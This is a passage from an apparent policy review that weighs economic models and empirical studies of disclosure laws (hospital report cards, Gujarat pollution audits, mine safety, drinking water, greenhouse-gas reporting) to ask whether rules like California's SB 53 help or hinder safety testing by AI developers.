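Earlier models agree that a disclosure duty weakens the incentive to test, but most treat the extra testing that firms do without a duty as waste. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) conclude that "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose." Testing is free in their model, so without a duty, buyers can assume that a silent seller is hiding the worst result. Under a duty, buyers can infer from silence only that the seller didn't test. According to Polinsky and Shavell, Joseph Farrell also observed in 1986 that firms have more reason to acquire information when they don't have to disclose it.

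Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) concludes that sellers have too much incentive to investigate when disclosure is voluntary, and that society should require them to disclose what they learn. Golding likewise finds that when testing is costly and disclosure is voluntary, firms never test too little and may test too much. In these models, some testing only helps one seller get a better price at another's expense.

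Polinsky and Shavell view the duty to disclose less favourably because the firm in their model usually captures only part of the value of its information. In Shavell's 1994 model, the seller has all the bargaining power and receives the full value that the buyer expects from the sale. A firm that sells to many people at one price leaves some of the benefit with them, so under a duty to disclose it will usually test less than it should. Neither model counts harm to people outside the sale, so it is less important which one describes a developer better.

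### Firms that already suspect bad news

These models assume that firms and buyers start with the same beliefs. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, drop this assumption. They imagine a homeowner who, after ten years in her house, suspects there is water under the foundations. If she hires a surveyor, she may have to tell buyers about the water, but if she doesn't, buyers can't distinguish her from owners who have no such suspicion. Owners who expect good news hire surveyors to set themselves apart from owners like her.

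The earlier numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose that a test costs 0.05, and that half the firms are confident, privately putting their chance of a bad result at 20 percent, while the other half are worried and put it at 80 percent. If firms must disclose their results, the confident firms test and the worried ones don't. Buyers infer that silent firms are the worried ones and expect a harm of 0.48 from them. Even with that penalty for silence, a test is worth only 0.0144 to a worried firm, compared with 0.1404 to a confident one. Letting firms withhold bad results raises the value for a worried firm to 0.0375, which is still less than the test costs.

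Under mandatory disclosure, the firms that most need to find a problem may be the least likely to look for it. Bar-Gill and Porat distinguish useful good news, such as learning that the ground can support an office building, from bad news that is useful because someone can repair the fault. Safety testing is mainly useful for finding faults to repair. In their basic model, mandatory disclosure is still better than voluntary disclosure, because a seller who can keep quiet never tells the buyer about a fault that the buyer could fix. But voluntary disclosure can be better if the seller can fix the fault before the sale. Developers can often do this by adding safeguards before release.

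They also propose a compromise in which sellers must disclose what they know, but only after the contract is concluded. Sellers would then have more reason to investigate than if they had to disclose before the sale, but less than if they could stay silent. A law that let developers publish test results some time after release might have a similar effect, though customers would start using the model without that information.

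### Reports due on fixed dates

Some disclosure rules require reports at regular intervals, as SB 53 does for internal use. *Dynamic Information Acquisition and Optimal Disclosure Frequency* (Lee and Marinovic, 2023) models how such a schedule affects when a manager looks for information. The firm is worth either 1 (good) or 0 (bad). News of its value reaches the manager at random, and he can pay to get it sooner. The manager wants a high share price, so he announces good news immediately and hides bad news.

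Investors become more suspicious the longer they hear nothing, and the share price falls. At first the manager doesn't pay for information, because the price is close to what he thinks the firm is worth. He starts once the price has fallen far enough that finding and announcing good news would justify the cost. With the paper's baseline figures and no compulsory reports, he waits for the price to fall from 0.85 to about 0.76, which takes about 5.6 periods.

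A compulsory report adds a third phase, in which the manager stops looking for information shortly before the reporting date. Suppose everyone gives the firm a 70 percent chance of being good. If he has learned nothing by that date, investors find out that he wasn't hiding anything, and the price returns to 0.7. If he pays for information the day before, the price will be 1 with a probability of 70 percent and 0 otherwise. That also averages 0.7, so paying doesn't raise the price he can expect. If reports are frequent enough, he never pays to look. With the baseline figures, a report every five periods would restore the price before it fell far enough to make looking worthwhile.

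The best reporting frequency in this model depends on the cost of the hidden investment that the manager makes at the start to improve the firm's chance of being good. The firm is very likely to be good if investment is very cheap, and very likely to be bad if it is very expensive. In both cases there is little uncertainty, so the price falls slowly while the manager is silent and he has little reason to pay for information. Frequent reports can then keep investors informed without discouraging much information gathering. At intermediate costs, the firm's quality is more uncertain and the price falls faster during a silence, so less frequent reports are better because they give the manager time to gather information and announce it.

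This conclusion is provisional. The 2023 draft calls the relationship between investment cost and the best reporting interval U-shaped in one place and hill-shaped in another. *Dynamic Information Acquisition, Investment, and Disclosure* (Lee and Marinovic, 2025), the article that came out of the draft, doesn't mention compulsory reports in its abstract. A separate working paper, *On the Optimal Frequency of Mandatory Disclosure* (2024), takes up the question and finds that reports should be most frequent when profitability is very low or very high. All this work looks for the interval that maximizes the firm's value, which may not be the best one for safety. Regulators are reconsidering the same choice for company accounts, and on May 5, 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed letting American companies report twice a year instead of quarterly, according to *Should Directors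 Control Reporting Frequency* (2026).

In Lee and Marinovic's model, the manager stops looking because saying he has nothing to report restores his firm's share price. SB 53's summaries of internal use go confidentially to a state office, so they can't directly restore a developer's share price. Transparency reports are public, but they are due when a model is released, and the company chooses that date. A developer that expected an awkward result could postpone the test until after the release, unless its own framework required the test earlier.

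### How AI developers differ from the firms in the models

In most of these models, the incentive to test comes from buyers, but a catastrophe of the kind SB 53 covers would mostly hurt people who aren't the developer's customers. If buyers ignored this harm completely, test results wouldn't affect sales. The firm would then have no commercial incentive to test even without a disclosure duty, so the duty couldn't weaken that incentive.

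Developers may still fear how officials, investors and the press would react to a bad result, so the duty to publish could discourage testing more than it does in Polinsky and Shavell's model. Suppose a good result brings a developer no benefit, and a bad one, which has a 10 percent chance of occurring, would cost it $50 million in delay and scrutiny if published. The duty then reduces the expected value of the test by $5 million, and a developer with no other reason to test wouldn't run it even if it were free. Strict liability for harm to strangers would give it another reason, but only up to the amount it could pay, and the harm from a catastrophe might exceed that amount.

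Developers run many tests for other reasons, which limits how much testing a disclosure duty could discourage. A company that sells a coding model needs to know how well the model finds and fixes software flaws, and much of that testing also shows how well the model could exploit them. The extra cost of a cyberattack test may then be low enough for the company to run it under either rule, as a firm with a cost below 0.0225 does in the worked example. Tests of how much a model could help with biological weapons have less commercial use. If a disclosure duty reduces AI testing, it will probably mostly reduce tests like these and the extra weeks of elicitation that the product team doesn't need.

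SB 53 makes missing tests visible to some extent, since readers can compare a company's framework with its transparency report. But in these models, visibility alone can reduce testing. In Lee and Marinovic's model, a manager never looks for information if his investors share his beliefs and can see whether he is looking. What he found could move the share price up or down, but looking wouldn't raise the price on average, so he has no reason to pay for it. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms that haven't tested would like to prove it, because buyers would then stop suspecting them of hiding a bad result. Visible gaps therefore improve testing only if someone penalises them. The penalty could come from a customer who assumes that the developer avoided the test for a reason, as in Bar-Gill and Porat's model, or from an attorney general enforcing the company's framework.

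The models also assume that firms can prove good results. This is harder for a developer, because a good result usually means that its model failed at a dangerous task, and a weak test can produce the same result. Outsiders who can't tell the difference should give the developer less credit for a good result, which makes a thorough test less valuable under either rule. Polinsky and Shavell's model also assumes that a firm either tests or doesn't, whereas a developer can test less thoroughly by running ten attempts instead of a hundred. *Test Design* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that simple pass/fail tests tend to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide. A disclosure duty might therefore make tests easier to pass without changing how many are run, and counting the tests in published reports would miss this.

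Bad results raise a different problem, because officials have to find out that they exist. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can at least sometimes discover what a firm knows, since it can compel testimony and documents. Frontier developers keep test logs and employ many people who have seen them, so this assumption is plausible. But SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation wouldn't by itself deter a company that expected to lose $50 million by publishing. Companies that hide bad results despite the duty have much the same incentive to test as before, but the public doesn't learn what they found.

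### Adding a duty to test

A disclosure duty of this kind needs to be paired with a testing duty. If a firm must run a test whatever it expects to find, having to publish the result gives it no reason to skip the test. Golding also argues that firms that must test have more reason to improve their product, because they can no longer claim not to know how good it is.

Compulsory testing can still cost more than it is worth. In the worked example, making every firm test and publish would lower welfare from 0.187 under the disclosure duty alone to about 0.138. The average test would cost 0.08 but benefit buyers and firms by only about 0.034. The case for making AI developers test therefore rests mainly on harm to people outside the sale, which this calculation leaves out. If a danger could kill dozens of strangers, a test could easily be worth running even if neither the developer nor its customers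 would pay for it.

The testing duty also has to be specific. Under SB 53, a company can omit from its framework a test whose result it fears. Even under the European Code, which names the risks to assess, a company testing for cyberattacks can choose an easy simulated network or stop after ten attempts. A rule that fixed the network and the number of attempts would prevent this, but it would have the same weakness as specifying a 150-pound bicycle rider. Developers would have no duty to test beyond the prescribed conditions, and a newer model might be dangerous in ways those conditions don't cover.

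An official or auditor with access to the test records could instead judge whether the company had made a serious effort, and ask for another test if it hadn't. Polinsky and Shavell's doubt about regulators applies here too, since the reviewer would need to know enough about the model to recognise a weak test. The reviewer could also check internal messages and abandoned pilot runs for signs that staff, like Bar-Gill and Porat's worried seller, expected trouble and then didn't look for it.

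## Experiments on people and organisations whose work is reported

Economic models describe firms that calculate whether a test will be profitable. Experiments can show how people and organisations behave when they know others will see their work. The most relevant experiments studied students, managers, hospitals and pollution auditors, so applying their results to a team testing an AI model requires some care.

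### Having to justify a judgement

Psychologists define accountability as the expectation of having to justify one's views to others. In a typical experiment, all participants do the same judgement task, but the experimenter warns only some of them that they will have to explain their answers. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed this research and found that accountability can weaken a bias, leave it unchanged or strengthen it.

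Having to justify a judgement to others helps most when people know they will have to do it before they form an opinion. The audience should also be well informed, interested in how they reached the judgement, and hard to predict. People who don't know what the audience wants to hear can't simply agree with it, so their best preparation is to look for objections. People who do know the audience's views tend to move towards them, and those who have already committed themselves tend to put their effort into defending their choice.

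An AI evaluator is well placed to benefit from outside scrutiny if she learns months in advance that a specialist will question her methods, but one who has to write the safety case after the company has announced a launch date will probably end up defending the launch. California's SB 53 could produce either situation. Testers know about the duty to report long before a model is ready, but the report is due only at release, and testers can usually guess which result their managers would like.

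*Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies, who also had to please someone at work, took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability didn't always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could lead them to favour what was acceptable to the people they answered to. Hall (2015) lists other studies that link accountability to wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations.

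The effect of accountability also depends on what people have to justify. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, had participants choose a product for a company to back, told them it had done badly, and asked how much more money to give it. Participants who expected to be evaluated on how they made the decision committed less to the failing product than those who expected to be evaluated on the results. Setting a minimum target in advance had a similar effect, which supports the idea that AI developers should set their danger thresholds before seeing any test results.

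Regulators of frontier AI have little choice but to judge testers by their process, because catastrophes are too rare to judge them by outcomes. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experimental research that focuses mainly on the benefits of judging process, but it also points out what that research overlooks. One risk is that people learn to follow the approved steps without caring whether they work. Laboratory tasks are also usually short, and mistakes have little consequence for participants, whereas an evaluator may own shares in the company whose launch she could delay.

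### Explaining how something works

Writing a safety argument involves explaining something, which can change how well the writer thinks she understands it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil (2002) demonstrated this effect with everyday objects. They first taught participants to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener, and wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them. They rated their understanding again after answering a question that tested it and reading an expert's explanation.

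People rated their understanding of the mechanisms lower after trying to explain them than before. Psychologists call the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Researchers have since found it in children and in experts, so technical training doesn't remove it.

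*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may overrate their understanding of a device because they confuse knowing how to use it with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. AI evaluators seem especially prone to this confusion, since someone who has spent weeks prompting a model knows a lot about operating it but may know little about why it succeeds or fails. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people also believe they know whatever they could easily look up. In a large company, each team may think it understands a test because another team has the details.

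This is good evidence that writing an explanation can reveal ignorance to the writer, even if nobody else reads it. However, Rozenblit and Keil measured only ratings, not whether people went on to fill the gaps they noticed. The effect also depends on explaining a mechanism, so reporting only a score is unlikely to produce it. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends preregistration, in which scientists record their predictions and planned analysis before they collect data. He argues for it but does not test it in an experiment. An AI team could easily adopt it by writing down the success rate it expects and why.

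### Public and private reports on Wisconsin hospitals

In 2001 the Alliance, a group of Wisconsin employers that buys healthcare together, published ratings of 24 hospitals based on their deaths and complications. The report listed the best hospitals at the top and the worst at the bottom, and it reached the public through the Madison newspaper, employers, libraries and a website. *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003) compared this public reporting with private feedback. The researchers randomly assigned the state's other 98 general hospitals to receive either a private report on their own performance or no report.

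About nine months later, the researchers asked the hospitals what they were doing to improve. After exclusions, the study included 115 hospitals, and at least one person replied from 94 percent of them. *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005) then examined how the hospitals had performed over two years. The table combines the main results of both studies.

| | Public report | Private report | No report |
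|---|---|---|---|
| Average improvement activities in obstetrics, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Average improvement activities in cardiac care, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Hospitals with low obstetric scores that were working to reduce haemorrhage | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Hospitals with low obstetric scores that still had them two years later | 1 of 8 | About two-thirds of 15 | Nearly two-thirds of 12 |

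The differences in activity were statistically significant for both kinds of care. The obstetric test compared the public group with the other two groups combined. The haemorrhage result was much stronger (p < 0.001), although it came from only 34 hospitals. Hospitals with private reports knew as much about their own obstetric performance as those in the public report, so knowledge alone doesn't explain why the publicly reported hospitals did more.

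But the 24 hospitals in the public group were there because they served the Alliance's area, not through random assignment, and the Alliance may already have made them more attentive to quality. The researchers also took no baseline survey, so they relied on the hospitals' own accounts of when each activity began. Some activities began before the report, though the public group had started more new ones than the other groups had. The only randomised comparison is between hospitals given a private report and hospitals given none, and those two groups differed by just 0.5 obstetric activities and 0.1 cardiac ones.

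Publication also made hospitals defensive. Staff at the publicly rated hospitals rated the validity of the data 2.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.6 in the private group, and those with the worst obstetric scores were the most critical. They may have been defending themselves as Lerner and Tetlock describe, but these hospitals also reported doing the most to improve. When the publicly rated hospitals explained how their scores would rise, 62 percent mentioned improvement work, while 15 percent expected a rise only because they would change how they coded their cases, which would improve the report without improving care.

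The two-year results are less clear than the last row of the table suggests. The difference shown there is statistically significant (p = 0.04) but based on very few hospitals. After Hibbard and colleagues adjusted for hospital size and the differing precision of the scores, the public and private groups had both improved more than the group with no report, but they did not differ significantly from each other. A difference in favour of public reporting appeared only when the researchers excluded one large hospital, the only one in the public group whose rating had fallen. Because they excluded it after seeing the results, this is weak evidence that publication works better than private feedback. The evidence that private feedback works better than none is stronger because it comes from the randomised groups.

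Reputation seems to have mattered more than lost business. Hospitals expected the report to affect their public image but not their share of patients, and insurance claims for 2,234 hospital stays showed no shift towards the better-rated hospitals. But many local people remembered the ratings. Before the report, 40 percent of those surveyed could name a low-rated hospital, and soon after it, 63 percent of those who had come across it could.

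The ranking in the Wisconsin report made it easy to see which hospitals had done badly. AI developers care about their reputations too, but SB 53's reports are unstandardised, so readers would struggle to rank developers by their testing. The three groups of hospitals had much the same overall priorities, such as pain control and preventing falls, and the public group did more only in the areas that the report covered. An AI company under similar pressure might do more about the risks that the law names and leave the rest of its testing unchanged.

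### The randomised trial in Ontario

According to The Hospitalist, nearly a dozen studies have found fairly consistently that public reporting prompts hospitals to start improvement work. *Effectiveness of Public Report Cards for Improving the Quality of Cardiac Care* (Tu, Donovan and colleagues, 2009) tested whether care improves as well. The study randomly assigned roughly half of 86 Ontario hospital corporations to get a public report card in January 2004 and the rest to get one in September 2005.

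The cards showed how often hospitals gave recommended treatment, using 12 measures for heart attacks, such as giving aspirin within six hours of arrival, and six for heart failure. Nurses employed by the study took the data from patients' records, so hospitals could not inflate their own results. The researchers compared the groups' care in the year from April 2004, when only the first group had its cards. Five hospitals dropped out, leaving 81 in the analysis.

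For heart attacks, the hospitals with early report cards went from giving 57.4 percent of the recommended treatments to 65.6 percent, while the other hospitals went from 56.5 to 63.6 percent. Without this control group, the early group's whole improvement of 8 percentage points might have been attributed to the report cards. After adjustment, the early group's advantage was 1.5 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.2 to 5.1. For heart failure it was 0.6 points (−4.5 to 5.7). The results are therefore consistent with a benefit of a few points, but a large one is unlikely.

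Looking at the measures separately doesn't change this conclusion much. Two of the 18 improved significantly more in the early group, but even if the report cards had no effect, about one would be expected to differ significantly by chance, in either direction, at the usual 5 percent level.

Yet the hospitals did respond to publication. In the early group, 73 percent said they had started at least one project on heart attack care because of the report cards, compared with 47 percent in the other group. This weakens the case for treating Wisconsin's activity counts as a sign of better care. Tu and colleagues suggest that each hospital chose a few measures to focus on, so the gains may have been too scattered to show up in an average.

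The death rates are some evidence that the main measures missed a real benefit. Thirty-day mortality among heart attack patients was 2.5 percentage points lower in the early group (95 percent interval 0.1 to 4.9). Ten of these hospitals had changed their rules so that emergency doctors could give clot-dissolving drugs without consulting a specialist, which could plausibly save lives. But mortality was one of several secondary outcomes, and the difference was only just significant (p = 0.045), so it is best treated as a hypothesis for another trial to test.

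Several features of the trial may have hidden an effect. The news coverage reached an estimated 12 million people, and some hospitals in the delayed group began improving before they received their own results. The published data were about three to five years old, and the researchers issued only one card during the comparison. Reports on AI models would be more recent and more frequent. But hospitals had an agreed list of treatments to give, while an AI team told that its elicitation is weak may not know which method would work better.

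The trial also suggests a way to study AI testing. A developer announcing a new evaluation programme is comparable to a hospital saying it has started a project. To find out whether the testing has improved, someone independent would have to read the test logs, as the nurses read the patients' records, and ideally compare the developer with one that had no duty to report. Such comparisons are hard to arrange because only a few companies build frontier models and the same laws cover most of them.

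### Changing who chooses and pays the auditor in Gujarat

The nurses in Ontario worked for the researchers, but many regulators rely on inspectors hired by the companies they inspect. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed this arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Auditors visit three times a year, measure pollution and send a report to the state's Pollution Control Board. Under the original system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

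Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. The price was so low that some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the old ones. Plants under the new rules had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. If each reading had an independent 20 percent chance of selection, an auditor who invented ten readings would have had an 89 percent chance of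 having at least one re-checked (1 − 0.8^10).

In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers subtracted the re-checked reading from the auditor's reading and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the re-checks, a measure of their spread. They averaged the results separately for water and air, then averaged those two figures. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

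The researchers also arranged re-checks at some plants under the old rules, without telling their auditors that this might happen. For particulates, a form of air pollution, these auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the re-checks found that 59 percent did. The auditors reported 73 percent of plants as emitting between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, but the re-checks found only 19 percent in that range. The auditors seem to have written down numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

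Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings across all pollutants as complying with the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points (standard error 3.9, 95 percent interval roughly 16 to 31), or about 80 percent. Some false reporting continued, since auditors under the new rules still placed 39 percent of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the re-checks.

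In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules, and these firms reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so better auditors joining the new scheme can't fully explain the improvement. About three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, but the share was similar in both groups, and the results held when Duflo and colleagues adjusted for which plants filed.

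Pollution also fell. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, a research network to which the experimenters belong, reports a 28 percent fall. Honest reports probably mattered because the regulator could act on them. About a tenth of the plants had had their water or electricity cut off in the year before the experiment. SB 53's fines are a much weaker threat to a frontier developer than such a cutoff is to a plant.

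Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they couldn't measure each one's effect separately. They found non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments in the second year improved reporting further. They also argue that the changes depend on each other, because higher pay wouldn't stop auditors from taking bribes if nobody re-checked the readings, and re-checks would be less effective if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to find work. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. California's expert panel has suggested something similar for AI, but the Gujarat results don't show that random assignment alone would be enough.

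Re-checks could work for AI if a second team repeated a random sample of tests on the same version of the model with the same tools. That would expose invented results and might expose selectively reported ones. It wouldn't expose weak elicitation if the second team had to follow the same instructions. But a second team with better methods might find dangerous abilities that an honest first team had missed. In Gujarat, pollution auditors and their checkers used the same standard procedures, which made a gap between their readings much easier to interpret. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

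The experiment measured the honesty of outside auditors and the pollution that plants released, but not whether plants monitored their own pollution more carefully. It is therefore stronger evidence for independent checks on AI companies than for the claim that these checks would improve internal testing. A plant can cut its emissions by running its filters more often, without learning anything new about its hazards. Similarly, a developer could respond to an honest audit by adding a safeguard without changing its own tests.

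The auditors in Gujarat reported to a regulator, so the experiment doesn't show what publication would add. Some of the same researchers studied the effect of publication in neighbouring Maharashtra, where a programme launched in 2017 rates large plants from one to five stars on their emissions and publishes the ratings. According to J-PAL, pilot results suggest that publicly rated plants are more likely to receive a legally actionable communication from the regulator. Publication may therefore influence companies partly by prompting officials to act. For AI, a vague transparency report could lead an attorney general to ask for the test records behind it.

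## Before-and-after studies of safety under disclosure laws

Legislatures rarely choose at random which companies must report, as the researchers in Ontario did with hospitals. Economists who study disclosure laws therefore compare the companies a law covered with those it happened to leave out. This method is less reliable than a randomised trial, but it can show what happened when a legal duty applied to a whole industry for years.

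The usual method is difference-in-differences. Suppose injuries fall from 10 to 7 a year at mines covered by a new law, and from 10 to 8 at other mines. The covered mines have a decline that is larger by one injury, so researchers attribute that one to the law. They assume that without the law, injuries would have fallen by the same amount in both groups. This is more plausible if the groups followed similar trends beforehand, but another event could still affect only one group around the time the law takes effect.

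### Mine safety records in financial reports

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a section of the Dodd-Frank financial reform act that requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to list serious safety citations, penalties and deaths in their quarterly and annual reports. American companies must also announce within four business days any order to clear part of a mine because of imminent danger. The mine safety regulator already posted inspection results on its website, typically within a day, so the law mainly put public information where more people would see it.

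In *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) compared mines belonging to the 151 companies under this duty with mines whose owners had no such duty, using data from 2002 to 2013. Relative to the other mines, citations per hour of inspection fell by 11 percent at the covered mines and injuries fell by 13 percent. They counted only injuries that led to death, permanent disability or at least a week off work, because companies can't easily hide these. Covered mines averaged 1.45 such injuries per 200,000 hours, about a year's work for 100 people, so the reduction is roughly one injury a year for every 500 workers. Covered coal mines also produced 7.1 percent less coal per hour of labour, at an estimated cost of 0.9 percent of revenue, which suggests that they had changed how they worked.

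The main threat to this result is that public anger after the Upper Big Branch disaster may have put more pressure on publicly traded companies than on private ones, whatever the law required. Christensen and colleagues checked for this by looking at an earlier case. After 12 or more miners died in West Virginia in January 2006, Congress passed a safety law that applied to every mine, and publicly traded and private companies responded to it in much the same way. This similarity is reassuring, but it comes from only one earlier case.

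Inspectors might also have become reluctant to issue serious citations once companies had to publish them in financial reports. If inspectors had recorded serious violations as minor ones instead, minor citations should have risen. But minor citations also fell, even though companies didn't have to publish them.

Investors are one plausible source of the pressure. Before the law, share prices barely moved when the regulator posted an imminent danger order on its website. Once companies also had to announce these orders, prices fell by an average of 0.7 percent over five days, though the drop was significant only at the 10 percent level. Some executives may also have learned more about their mines' safety records. Mine managers already knew about their citations, but the average company in the study owned about 24 mines, and for some owners mining was a sideline. Berkshire Hathaway, the investment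 group, for example, had to list the citations of coal mines and clay pits run by its subsidiaries. Senior managers now had to sign off on such records every quarter, which Christensen and colleagues suggest may have directed their attention to safety.

For AI, the study suggests that where a company publishes its results can matter, as well as whether it publishes them. SB 53 lets a developer put its transparency report on its own website, where investors and directors may never see it. However, the mine companies were publishing the findings of government inspectors, who visited each underground mine at least four times a year. AI developers mostly publish their own findings, so greater publicity could also give them a stronger reason not to look for problems.

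### Water reports for customers

American water suppliers monitor their own water, which makes them more like AI developers. Since 1999 they have had to give customers a yearly report on any contaminants they detected and any drinking-water standards they violated. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report to households. Smaller ones could publish it locally, and very small ones could supply it on request.

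Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, used this difference to study 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that having to mail the reports reduced large suppliers' violations by 30 to 44 percent. In *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, a summary for general readers, they estimated that the more serious health violations fell by 40 to 57 percent. Large suppliers had previously committed about one violation every two years, so the overall reduction would make that about one every three to three and a half years. But large and small suppliers also differ in their staff, equipment and budgets, and their violation rates could have diverged after 1998 for other reasons.

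In the follow-up, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022) studied more than 46,000 suppliers across the country. They matched suppliers on their characteristics and past violations, and found that disclosure reduced health violations by about 33 percent. The effect lasted for at least the four years they could observe. This broadly supports the Massachusetts result, but nationally, having to disclose seemed to matter more than how suppliers did it, and any extra benefit from mailing the reports was less certain.

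The two studies also led to different explanations. In their summary of the Massachusetts study, Bennear and Olmstead thought political pressure from customers was a likely cause. They doubted that suppliers had learned anything from compiling the reports, because suppliers already had to monitor their water and report violations to the state. Baker and colleagues found in the national data that suppliers responded similarly whatever their customers' income, race or politics, which made political pressure seem less likely. They now consider learning and better internal processes "perhaps the most likely" explanation.

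The case for learning is weaker than that change of mind suggests. Baker and colleagues had no data on suppliers' internal practices and reached this explanation mainly by ruling out others. The earlier objection also still applies, since suppliers already had the figures. Even the smallest suppliers had to compile a report, so compiling one can't by itself explain why suppliers that published their reports did better than suppliers that only provided copies on request. Managers who dreaded seeing their violations in the local newspaper would also have responded in much the same way in rich and poor towns.

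The national study leaves out monitoring violations, which American regulators record when a supplier fails to take a required sample, even though these would be the most informative outcome about testing. Baker and colleagues didn't analyse them because government auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 16 percent of them to the federal database, compared with 76 percent of health violations. Their results therefore can't show whether suppliers tested their water more carefully. A supplier can also reduce its recorded violations by choosing when and where to sample, which a later section covers.

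### Greenhouse-gas reports and comparison with rivals

Most disclosure laws make companies compile figures and publish them at about the same time, so researchers can't tell whether compiling or publishing them changed the companies' behaviour. The American greenhouse-gas reporting programme separated the two steps. Thousands of industrial facilities had to start measuring their emissions in 2010 and report them to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which first published the data in January 2012.

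In *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, Tomar (2023) compared these American facilities with Canadian ones, many of which had been reporting publicly since 2004. After the American data became public, emissions from the American facilities fell by 7.9 percent relative to the Canadian ones. The reduction was concentrated in industries such as cement, which can't easily move production abroad, so companies don't seem to have achieved it by shifting their emissions to other countries.

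The comparison's main weakness is that it depends on just two countries. Anything else that reduced American emissions in 2012 but not Canadian ones could look like an effect of publication. Tomar adjusted for the price of natural gas, which had become more plentiful in the United States and emits less carbon dioxide than oil, but no adjustment can cover every difference between two economies.

Tomar found no significant fall in emissions in 2010 and 2011, when facilities were measuring but the public couldn't see the results. One of his more precise estimates has a 95 percent confidence interval from a 3.1 percent fall to an 11 percent rise. Taken at face value, this rules out measurement alone producing a fall as large as the one that followed publication. But facilities hadn't measured their emissions before 2010, so he had to estimate the earlier figures from their carbon monoxide emissions,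 and his estimates explained only 42 percent of the variation when he tested the method on known data. He leaves any stronger claim about this period to later research.

Facilities seem to have used the published data to compare themselves with their rivals, which Tomar calls benchmarking. His best evidence comes from the delay in publication. In 2012, plant managers could see their rivals' figures for 2010 but not for 2011. Plants that looked bad next to their local rivals in the 2010 data cut their emissions more in 2012, while their position in the unpublished 2011 data did not significantly predict cuts. If high emitters were improving for reasons unrelated to publication, the 2011 data, being more recent, should have predicted the cuts better. This test uses only American plants, so differences between the United States and Canada can't explain the result.

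His other evidence for benchmarking is more mixed. Emissions became more similar within industries. Companies that had often looked up rivals' financial filings cut emissions by about 7 percentage points more than other companies. However, the difference was significant only in a larger dataset that identified firms with 60 percent accuracy. Plants that started out unlike their rivals seem to have moved towards the same production processes, but the average similarity between plants didn't rise.

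Benchmarking was practical because the reports were detailed and used common units. Many facilities had to report on individual boilers and furnaces, so an engineer could see where a competitor was doing better. AI developers would need similarly detailed reports to learn from each other's testing, but SB 53 doesn't require them.

American plants in states whose senators supported climate legislation cut their emissions by about 5 percentage points more than others, which suggests that companies were also trying to avoid stricter laws. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public.

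Studies of a British carbon disclosure law report similar effects. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) found that listed British companies reduced their emissions by about 8 percent relative to other European firms after a disclosure duty began in 2013. An earlier version of the paper put the reduction at 14 to 18 percent, and *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) estimated about 16 percent for the same law. The size of the estimated effect depends on researchers' choices of data and methods.

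The studies' explanations differ as well. An abstract of *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* attributes the British reduction to pressure from institutional investors, other stakeholders and competitors. According to Tomar, the emissions data in these studies were available elsewhere before the law. The British results are therefore closer to the mining study, in which wider circulation of known facts had an effect, than to a case of companies measuring something for the first time.

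### Were managers surprised by their own toxic releases?

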